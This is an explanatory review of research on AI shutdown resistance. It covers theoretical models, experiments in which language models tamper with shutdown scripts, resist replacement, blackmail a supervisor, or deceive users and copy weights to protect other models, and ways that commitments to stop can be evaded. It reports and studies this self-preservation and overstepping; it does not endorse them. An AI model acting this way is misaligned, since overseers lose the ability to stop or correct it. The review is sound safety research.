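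### Trained agents in unfamiliar situations

Thornley takes an agent's preferences as given, while Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from its training. They build on work that includes *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. According to that paper, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. But training shapes an agent's goal, so the goal isn't a random pick from all possible reward functions.

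Training does not fully determine an agent's goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which during training is always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are therefore both consistent with the agent's training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible goal set* as all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these reward functions, and that each is equally likely.

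Their argument then works by swapping rewards. Suppose the vacuum cleaner arrives in a building unlike any it trained in. It can shut down, or go to one of three rooms and stay there indefinitely. Under the reward function it has learned, shutting down happens to earn a single reward of 5, and the three rooms earn 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. (Krakovna and Kramar let the reward for shutdown take any non-negative value, rather than fixing it at 0.) With γ = 0.9, the best room is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the robot shuts down. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for any one of the rooms, that room is worth 50 and shutdown at most 0.3, so the robot stays on.

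The swap affects only states that the robot never visited in training, so the new reward function fits the training as well as the old one and is equally likely. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on, so at least three quarters of the set leads the robot to avoid shutdown. With n such rooms, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

The robot's patience also matters, because the swap is certain to work only if discounted visits to the room add up to more than one. A room that the robot reaches on its third move counts for 8.1 visits when γ = 0.9, but only 0.05 when γ = 0.2, so the argument does not apply in the second case.

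Krakovna and Kramar's stated simplifying assumptions include that the agent learns a goal at all, that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training, and that every compatible goal is equally likely. Thorstad considers the last of these implausible. He gives the example of a person who comes across an unattended albino snake. The person doesn't need previous experience of albino snakes to know that they shouldn't steal it, and the further options of killing it or scaring children with it hardly make them less likely to walk away. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, an artificial agent would walk away at most half the time, and less often with each added option. Thorstad argues that current systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests would probably recognise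 one in an unfamiliar building.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more generally that results depending on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence. The n/(n + 1) figure depends on such assumptions, so it is a poor estimate of how often real systems would avoid shutdown. Without relying on them, the CoinRun example shows that an agent can behave perfectly in training while pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Experiments on language models are better evidence of how often unintended goals lead to shutdown resistance than a count of reward functions is.

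### If running is itself the goal

Thorstad's objections are weaker for an agent that values continuation as an end. Survival is already one of its goals, so the case for resistance doesn't need a further argument that survival serves them. Its other goals can still outweigh survival. After the third room, the vacuum cleaner with c = 1 gains 3.0 from continuing to run, so it accepts a stop only if it expects continuing to set back its other goals by more than 3.0. Altman's Type A agent, which counts only its time alive, has no other goals that could outweigh survival.

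The point about requests weakens in the same way. Suppose the robot concludes from a request that running on would deprive its owner of sleep, and it values her sleep at 2 points. A robot with c = 0 that has finished its work will stop. The robot with c = 1 still prefers running, by 3.0 − 2 = 1.0. For a Type A agent, the only relevant information in a request is that someone may be about to stop it, which is a reason to act quickly. An agent that values running could also put a very high value on honouring requests, but somebody would have to give it that second value.

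The objection to equal likelihood applies to the earlier question of how likely training is to produce this kind of agent, not to the agent itself, whose goal is already settled. Thornley's first theorem applies without the second, because the agent's description includes its preference about the button. Whether the agent resists still depends on whether it has a way to, and on how much it would have to give up to do so.

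### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a goal that would give a robot a reason to keep its off switch working. In their off-switch game, the robot's only aim is to do what is good for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and can take it without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

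Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. (These numbers and the calculations with c below are illustrative and don't come from the published work.) If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0. If it waits, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the average is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, and the robot does better by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the human always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

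This works because the human's decision to stop the robot carries information about the robot's action. In the off-switch game, the human stops the robot precisely when its action would be harmful, so a robot whose goal is to avoid harm benefits from waiting for the human's decision. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting could never be better than the better of acting and switching itself off.

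*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell in which a robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident that its plan is good. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He believes that its value to her is between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. If Rob instead believes that the value is between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better.

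If deferring has only a small advantage, a little human error can remove it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. In the example with +2 and −2, a human who makes the wrong choice with probability q reduces the value of deferring from 1 to 1 − 2q. Because the robot is completely unsure in that example, deferring remains better until the human does no better than chance. A robot already certain of the right action loses by deferring to anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms this in a model where the robot learns from the human's stated preferences. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but with a human of limited rationality it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic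 Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and degrees of irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues object that this paper unrealistically represents an irrational human as someone who tries to make things as bad as possible.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that underrates its own knowledge is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also acknowledge that the robot in their model learns what the human wants only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

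### Two reasons a robot might not defer

Neth argues that the result depends on strong assumptions even for a robot that cares only about the human. The first is that the robot values learning. I. J. Good proved that a decision-maker that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability is never made worse off, on average, by free information. But a robot designed to give extra weight to worst cases may rationally avoid information because it might be misled. The standard rule is also generally too hard to compute, so a realistic robot can only approximate it. If the robot gives any probability to updating wrongly, it should refuse even free information in some situations.

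The second assumption is that the robot understands the human correctly. Rob might hear Alice through a noisy channel and mistake a "yes" for a "no", or the reverse. In the case where booking is worth 40, if Rob mishears with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so he does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Neth concludes that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee deference. A clear channel would help with mishearing, but not with the first problem.

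### Adding a value for running

Neth's robot still has no interest in its own survival. Suppose the robot in the +2 or −2 example also gains c if it keeps running, and that the human always decides correctly. Deferring is worth 1 + c/2, because the robot has an even chance of being left on. Acting at once is worth 0 + c, because it is then certain to stay on. The robot therefore bypasses the human once c exceeds 2, even though it knows that the human will then get an average of 0 instead of 1.

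The threshold has a simple general form. Write U for the value of the action to the human. As long as the robot would rather act than switch itself off,

$$\text{value of deferring}-\text{value of acting}=\Pr(U<0)\times\big(\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]-c\big)$$

The expectation inside the brackets is the robot's estimate of the average harm from the actions that the human would stop. The robot defers only while that harm is greater than c. For Rob, the threshold for c is 20 when he thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, and 5 when he thinks it is worth between −10 and 90. The probability of a stop affects how much the robot gains or loses by deferring, but not which choice is better. A robot that values running is therefore most likely to bypass its owner when it expects its mistakes to do little harm.

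Human error lowers the threshold. If the human in the first example decides wrongly one time in ten, the robot bypasses her once c exceeds 1.6 instead of 2.

When a stop would make the robot lose several steps, c is the net value of all of them. Suppose the vacuum cleaner from the earlier example faces the +2 or −2 choice after cleaning the third room. With a fixed horizon, it has 3.0 to lose before step 4 and 2.4 before step 5, so it bypasses its owner both times. Before step 6 it has only 1.8 to lose, and from then on it defers. With a rolling horizon, it always has 3.0 to lose and bypasses her every time.

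## What tests of current AI systems show

Nobody writes down the goals of the large language models behind most current AI agents, so researchers put models in situations where they are about to be stopped and record what they do. A model that keeps running after an order to stop might value continuation for its own sake. It might instead be protecting an unfinished task or have misread its instructions, for example by concluding that the task mattered more than the order. Two changes to an experiment help to separate these explanations.

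| Why the model runs on | If no work is left when the stop comes | If the instructions clearly put the stop first |
|---|---|---|
| It values continuation as an end | It still has a reason to resist | It may resist anyway |
| It is protecting an unfinished task | It has no reason to resist | It may resist anyway |
| It misread its instructions | It stops, because nothing conflicts with the order | It stops |

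The middle column shows the robot vacuum cleaner's position after the third room, when a robot still has something to lose if c = 1 but not if c = 0.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions. Some models did so by tampering with the shutdown mechanism.

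Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

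The interpretability team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment to find out why models resisted. When instructed to comply, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight ahead with the shutdown in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning mentioned the need to complete its task or save its progress. When the team told the model explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini. Compliance remained at 100% when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced. It was also 100% without the clearer instructions when the shutdown came after the model had finished its task.

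These last two results count against the idea that the models valued continuation as an end. A system with that value would lose more from deletion than from an ordinary shutdown, and would still lose something by stopping after its work was done. The results don't exclude a weak preference for running, because a clear instruction could outweigh one. Gemini's reasoning also often mentioned that the situation might be a trick, so it may not have believed that anything would happen to it.

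Unclear instructions don't explain every case, either. Schlatter and colleagues told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if doing so interfered with its current task, and it still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% only when they told it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". The DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4. A model that gives way to a stronger instruction may also still have worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing the task. In that case it values continuation as a means to finishing the task, though so far developers can override this with the right instruction.

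Thorstad doesn't dispute that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he cautions against generalising from one kind of task. He also points out that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models, and that none of the models was about to cause significant harm.

### Stop requests in the middle of ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of AI agents at work, which look more like a normal job than a list of maths problems with a shutdown script attached. It cuts a recording at some point, inserts a request to stop, and has the model under test respond as if it had done the work so far. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the digital signature that shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all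 count as non-compliance.

The recordings come from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of software tasks, and from SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues used 50 tasks or sessions from each, six different stop requests, ten cutting points and seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

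The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench. For the third column, the researchers removed the signature check, so a request arrived as plain text from an unknown sender. For the last column, they again left out the check and hid a stop order in a file or query result that the model read during its task; in this test, stopping was a mistake.

| Model | Non-compliance, signature check available | Non-compliance, no signature check | Stopped by a planted order |
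|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance in the third column may therefore be caution about who sent the request. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine orders when it could not check them, and also ignored almost all the planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine order, but an outsider who could plant text in its files could usually have stopped it too.

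Doubt about the sender can't explain the cases in which a model verified the signature and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, these cases made up 60.8% of all non-compliance but less than 1% of all trials. In one such case, Kimi K3 postponed a scheduled shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another trial, it was ordered to stop because the budget was nearly exhausted, and it treated the order as a reason to hurry and apply its fix first.

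Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the reasons agents gave for not stopping. On SWE-chat, 25.8% of the non-compliant responses put the task first and 20.7% called the request suspicious. Another 18.5% agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks more like confusion about the controls than resistance. The published categories don't include a wish to keep running, so any such cases would be among the 17.1% labelled "other". The labels describe what the agents wrote, and the researchers don't treat them as proof of motive.

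On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and agents near the end more often wrote that they had almost finished. This rise is more consistent with agents protecting nearly complete work than with agents that valued running for its own sake until the job ended, since those would have had less to lose near the end. On Terminal-Bench, however, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle of the recordings and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because fewer responses there put the task first or called it nearly finished.

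Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts scored 0.948 and 0.975 out of 1. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.788, close to the 0.807 for a reference set of genuine conversations. The low non-compliance on SWE-chat is therefore harder to attribute to test recognition, although the models under test may not rate the transcripts as the two judges did.

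ShutdownMod tests whether a model complies with a shutdown request, not whether it would try to prevent one. An agent that talked its operator out of asking would count as fully compliant. Thornley's first theorem concerns this kind of prevention, so low rates of noncompliance in ShutdownMod don't contradict it. The model's goals in the trials also all came from its assigned task, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it had acquired a goal of its own in training. Because the test ends with the model's reply, choosing to stop doesn't show that a running process would have stayed off.

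### Failing to stop without resisting

A model can ignore a stop order because it doesn't recognize the order as one. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check the health of a server and, after their first or second command, sent an order to halt. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 trials. Their final reports never mentioned the order when it appeared at the end of a command's output. The reports always mentioned it when it appeared as a message in the conversation, but the agents still ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials on the same set-up.

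Agents also continue when they should stop, even when nobody has threatened to stop them. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models industrial data to analyse in stages, where each stage is valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For instance, an agent shouldn't analyse variation in measurements if the gauge that took them is unreliable. Peng and colleagues built matching versions of the same decision that differed in whether the data justified continuing. The agents chose correctly in 92% of cases where it did, but in only 19% of cases where it didn't. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly reported the result of the check, then ran the analysis which that result ruled out.

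Agents fail to stop partly because of what they take their job to be. When Peng and colleagues told agents that stopping was allowed, the highest-scoring agent's accuracy on decisions where it should have stopped or changed course rose from 23% to 79%, while the other twelve agents stayed below 50%. The highest-scoring agent's accuracy on decisions where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%.

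The agents in DMAIC-Bench had nothing to gain for themselves by continuing, since a justified early stop ended only the analysis. Peng and colleagues call the tendency to continue anyway "action bias" and don't claim to know its cause. To show that a model runs past shutdown orders because it values its own continuation, an experimenter would need to show that it does so more often than it runs past any other reason to stop.

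### Replacement and the protection of other models

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models in a situation with no unfinished task to protect. They gave each model the test scores of an AI system already in use and of a proposed replacement that was better on average, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once as the current system and once as the replacement. Its *self-preservation rate* is the share of the 1,000 scenarios in which it advised against switching as the current system but in favour of switching as the replacement. A model that judged only by the scores would give the same advice in both roles, so its rate would be zero.

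The rates for 23 models ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, and 13 were above 40%. When playing the current system, models with high rates often invented switching costs and risks that they dismissed as negligible when playing the replacement. The effect was largest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better. It persisted in several models even when the current system was known to produce malicious or vulnerable code more often than the replacement.

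Misread instructions explain only part of this. One version of the Qwen3-30B model had a rate of 76.6%, which fell to 32.1% when Migliarini and colleagues told the model to accept replacement. The rate fell only to 67.9% when they described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system (the same model with some further training).

But the same model argued for both systems, and only the prompt determined which one it was. As the replacement, it was not yet in use and had no operation to continue. A tendency to side with whichever role it was given would therefore produce the same reversals as a preference for continuing to run. To see which role caused the reversals, Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge as outsiders. In the models with the highest rates, the outsider's verdict usually matched the replacement's answer rather than the current system's, so the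 bias came mostly from reluctance to be replaced. When the scores differed only slightly, however, the outsider often preferred the current system too.

A low rate doesn't guarantee good judgement either. When the researchers used real test results and the models' own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement in 51% to 100% of trials, depending on the rival, and some of the rivals it accepted had lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure captures the choices models make under constraint, not the motives behind them.

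Other researchers have staged threats of shutdown inside a fictional company. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read invented emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in related research, and that some resorted to blackmail or leaks despite explicit instructions not to. Those instructions make it unlikely that the models misunderstood what was allowed, but the results don't show whether a model wanted to keep running or to go on pursuing some other goal. Anthropic said it hadn't seen such behaviour in actual use.

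*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews experiments by three research groups. It attributes self-preserving behaviour to training capable problem-solvers and then placing them in situations where a harmful action looks useful. According to the review, none of the groups claims that today's models have a stake in their own continued existence.

Models sometimes also act to keep other models running. Rogelberg describes a 2026 working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model. Their behaviours included deceiving users, disabling the shutdown and copying the other model's weights (the numbers that define it) elsewhere.

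Devotion to the task can't explain this result, because completing the task meant letting the shutdown happen, and the model's own operation wasn't under threat. The California researchers suggest that models may imitate the way people protect one another, or have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a model might defend itself for the same reason it defends another agent, without specially valuing its own continuation. All seven models protected another agent at least once, but this doesn't show how often any of them would do so.

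Evidence from outside the laboratory is also hard to connect with shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites the incident as a sign that AI systems now resist control outside the laboratory, but the investigators it quotes thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

### Detecting the goal behind the behaviour

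Since different goals can produce the same behaviour, some researchers have looked for traces of the goal itself. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) examines three small open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It identifies a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to self-preservation as a character trait. When a model under pressure to survive made a risky choice, its activity lay further along that direction than when it made a safe one. This correlation doesn't establish that the trait caused the choice, and a model convincingly playing a character who wants to survive might show the same activity.

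Altman tried to tell apart his two types of agent, one that maximises its time alive and one that maximises reward, using agents he had built himself, so he knew which was which. They moved around a 10-by-10 grid containing a goal and a shutdown trap. For each of 100 steps, he recorded seven numbers: the agent's two coordinates, its action and reward, a safety signal, its closeness to the goal and whether it was alive. He then used these records to train a quantum Boltzmann machine, a small network that runs on an ordinary computer but uses mathematics from quantum physics.

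The network has eight hidden units, which Altman divides into two halves, A and B. He computes an entropy for half A:

$$S=-\mathrm{Tr}\,(\rho_A\log\rho_A)$$

Here ρ_A is a matrix that describes the state of half A with the other half averaged out, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Altman interprets a high S as a sign that the two halves are tightly linked. He expected S to be higher for the records of Type A agents, because survival would be closely connected to everything else those agents did.

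In the main test, with 30 records of each type, the method classified every agent correctly. S averaged 0.381 higher for Type A agents, but to count as Type A, a record also had to pass three other measures and two filters that reject repetitive behaviour. On similar data, a simpler Boltzmann machine was 50% accurate and another standard network 71.7%. When Altman varied the relative weights agents gave to survival and reward, S rose with the weight on survival (correlation 0.934).

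The method did much worse with agents designed to be hard to classify. It misclassified 40% of the "high-entropy" control agents as Type A, along with 40% to 75% of agents that mimicked Type A behaviour. Altman had set 25% as the highest acceptable rate. When he moved the trained network to a different simulated world, a one-dimensional corridor, the difference in S fell to −0.035. In a separate test of larger grids, the difference shrank from 0.863 at ten by ten squares to 0.0025 at fifty by fifty.

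There is also a problem with what S measures. Altman gives the energy of the hidden units as

$$H(v)=-\sum_j a_j(v)\,h_j-\Gamma\sum_j\sigma^x_j$$

where v is the recorded behaviour, h_j is the state of hidden unit j, and a_j(v) is the influence of the record on that unit. The second sum lets each unit waver between its two states, with strength Γ. Every term involves a single unit, and no term links two of them. For any given record, the two halves are therefore independent, and S measures the disorder within one half instead of a link between them. It can still differ between the two types of agent, but not for the reason Altman gives.

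The method examines only the agent's recorded behaviour, not its internal workings. The hidden units belong to the network that Altman trained on those records. The method may pick up differences in behaviour that a human observer would miss, but it would give identical scores to two agents with identical records.

Altman's method would be harder to apply to a deployed language model. Such a model produces long stretches of text and tool use, which seven numbers per step can't capture, and the exact calculation is practical only for up to about ten hidden units. As a first check, Altman converted the grid records to text and ran them through DistilGPT2, a small language model, but its internal activity didn't distinguish the two types of agent. The check didn't test whether DistilGPT2 itself valued continuation.

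Anyone adapting the method would also need language models whose goals are known, to set the thresholds and measure the errors. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that might help, trained on example answers that treat the model's own continued operation as worth preserving. In 36 new conversational scenarios, the model that showed the strongest self-preservation had been trained on examples that gave it a personal stake in continuing, as well as practical reasons such as unfinished work. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for its own continuation but neither refused an order nor deceived anyone. Training a model to make that argument doesn't ensure that it would be willing to give up anything else to keep running, and that willingness is what distinguishes Altman's Type A agent.

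## What a commitment to stop consists of and why it may not hold

After the third room, a robot vacuum cleaner with c = 1 gains 3.0 by continuing to run. An owner who still wants it to stop there could have a commitment to stop built in. The designer has to specify what triggers the stop, who may order or waive it, and what must stop besides the robot's main program. If any of these is vague, a robot that prefers to keep running can do so without violating the wording of the commitment.

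### The trigger

| Trigger | Example | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Stop on 31 December | At midnight the robot is halfway down the stairs |
| Budget | Stop after using 50 kilowatt-hours | The robot switches on a second robot, which has a budget of its own |
| Finished task | Stop when three rooms are clean | The robot decides what counts as clean |
| Request | Stop when the owner says so | The voice comes from the television |
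| Capability level | Stop if it learns to open locked doors | The robot can fail the test on purpose |

People can check a date or a budget with a clock or a meter, without relying on the agent, but either limit may be reached at a bad time to stop. Stopping when the task is finished fits the owner's purpose better, but completion is harder to check. If the robot judges its own work, one with c = 1 gains 0.6 for every step it delays declaring the third room clean. If that declaration also earns the 10 points, a robot with c = 0 has an incentive to make it too early, while the floor is still dirty.

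Engineers often deal with this by having something other than the agent judge whether its work is complete. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the "harness", the software around a language model that supplies its objectives, retries and stopping rules. Some harnesses compare the work with a contract that a machine can check. This suits computer code with a set of tests better than a task such as "keep the customers happy". The judgment must also trigger the stop directly. In the industrial tests by Peng and colleagues, agents often reported a failed check correctly and then carried on.

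A request to stop works only if the agent can tell who sent it. A designer can also make stopping the default, so that the agent runs only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. If a capability test triggers the stop, an agent that would lose by passing has a reason to fail. The test may also miss abilities the agent gains from new tools or from other agents it directs.

### Who may order or waive a stop

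Someone has to be able to waive the commitment, because otherwise the robot would shut down even where stopping is unsafe, such as on the stairs. But a robot that would lose 3.0 by stopping gains 3.0 from a waiver, so it has a reason to influence whoever can grant one.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this kind of influence. His agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 points for each one. It always earns 1 point for each electric car. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button after the sixth step. But at any step it can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. The agent always switched to electric cars once people had pressed the button, but it also lobbied to delay the press. When one round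 of lobbying could delay it by 1.5 steps or more, nobody pressed the button during the factory's 25-step lifetime. An agent can therefore keep a commitment to stop when people press a button and still prevent them from pressing it.

Authority is harder to assign when an agent works for several people. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a program authorised by two sources, A and B. If A withdraws and the system deletes the program, B loses work that is still authorised. If the system leaves it unchanged, the program may keep using powers that came only from A. Zhu and Wang would let the program continue only after it switches, in a single step, to a justification based on B's authority alone, so A's stop can be complete while the program is still running.

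Sometimes nobody has authority over the whole system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), contrasts systems in which one organisation governs every agent with environments that several organisations share. In a shared environment, no organisation can act alone on the whole system. A company can still commit its own agent to stop, but it needs an agreement with the others to have their agents drop the work its agent gave them.

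### Work that outlives the agent

An agent can stop exactly when it should while work it started continues. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and detects that the agent's process has ended. But the queue has already accepted the message, so another program can still act on the reservation.

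Zhu and Wang reproduced the problem in a small test suite. In two runs they only cancelled the agent's work, and in a third they only withdrew its authorisation centrally. In all three, an action that the agent had scheduled earlier still took effect. The action failed in runs where the system responsible for executing it also rejected requests made under the old authorisation. They propose reporting a shutdown as complete, incomplete or indeterminate, so that missing evidence never counts as success.

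Stopping an agent can also trigger a new task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) considers one that starts when a regular signal from the agent disappears. Whoever stops the agent has to disable that task first. If a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops. The scope of a commitment to stop therefore includes the order of these steps.

An agent that creates sub-agents to do part of its work may not make them stoppable. Soares and colleagues, who introduced corrigibility in a 2015 paper, required that an agent have an incentive to build sub-agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Holtman tested this requirement by letting his factory agent build a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent that makes only petrol cars. A sub-agent that obeys a stop signal costs the same as one that ignores it. Holtman had adjusted the main agent's reward so that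 it no longer cared when people pressed the button, and this adjustment also left it with no preference between the two sub-agents.

He restored the preference with a penalty of 10,000 points. The penalty applies in any situation from which an agent pursuing the post-press goal could no longer reach a minimum score. The main agent then always built the stoppable line. The stop signal still took one step to arrive, so the second line made ten more petrol cars after the press.

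The penalty covers only sub-agents whose output the goal measures. If the goal counts cars, the main agent has no reason to make a sub-agent stoppable when it builds only petrol engines. Holtman considers penalising every unstoppable sub-agent, but this requires definitions of "stopped" and of a sub-agent "originally created by the agent" that leave few loopholes. He imagines that the agent has founded and subsidised a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines. After the button press, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is much less clear whether it should disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. One answer he suggests is to define stopping as reducing physical activity to a minimum in the parts of the world that the agent owns.

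In his proofs, Holtman assumes that an agent will usually want stoppable sub-agents anyway, because it can't be sure which sub-goals it will need later. That gives the agent a reason to keep its sub-agents under its own control, but it doesn't ensure that people can stop them after the main agent is gone.

### Copies, stored memory and resumption

When an AI agent can be copied, it may be unclear what its commitment to stop applies to. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that "the agent" could be a model, one running instance of it, a single conversation, or a swarm of instances working together. Ending a conversation ends the pursuit of its goal if no other conversation has that goal, but if every instance of the model shares the same goals, the others can still pursue them.

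Much depends on whether the goal is *indexical*, meaning it is achieved only if this particular agent achieves it. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. A Type A robot that counts only its own days alive has an indexical goal.

Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its models, partly because models that avoid shutdown pose safety risks. Arbel and colleagues argue that such a promise can get an agent to accept shutdown only if what is preserved shares the agent's goals. If the goals belong to one conversation with its accumulated memory, keeping only the weights does not preserve anything that shares them.

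There is little evidence about how current models treat their copies. In early versions of the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend self-interested concern to copies. But a model that can never run again can't finish its task, so concern for the task would also increase resistance. The threat of being wiped made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior once its instructions were clear.

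A designer can make the commitment cover things that people can list, such as processes, copies, scheduled jobs and access credentials, without deciding what the real agent is. For legal purposes, Arbel and colleagues propose companies that are owned by identifiable people but run by AI systems, with the company's digital certificate on every official act. A commitment could likewise cover everything that acts under a given certificate, however many copies that is, but it would miss any copy that found a way to act without one.

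The commitment must also specify who may restart the agent, from which saved state, and whether the restarted agent is still bound by it. Otherwise a copy made the day before the stop could carry on and correctly report that it never received an order to stop. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes that copying an agent's memory should not copy its authority, so only the authorised successor may resume as the agent's continuation, even if another copy has identical memories.

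### Plans that the planner abandons

Even with clear terms, a commitment can fail if all it amounts to is a plan in the agent's own reasoning. The economist Robert Strotz described in the 1950s how people behave when a plan that looks best today will no longer look best tomorrow. Later work on when to stop a process distinguishes three kinds of agent on this basis:

- A *naive* agent makes the best plan at every moment, as if it were going to keep to it, and makes another the next moment.
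- A *precommitted* agent makes one plan at the start and binds its later self to it, for example by a contract.
- A *sophisticated* agent can't bind its later self, but predicts what it will do and chooses the best present action given that prediction.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) gives the example of a naive smoker. The burden of quitting grows by about 65% per period, but the smoker weighs a burden s periods away at only 1/(1 + s) of its size. If quitting now is a burden of 1, quitting next period feels like 1.65/2 = 0.82, and quitting in two periods like 2.72/3 = 0.91. He therefore plans to quit next period. When that period comes, the proportions are the same, so he puts it off again and never quits. After ten periods, the burden is about 148 times what it was at the start.

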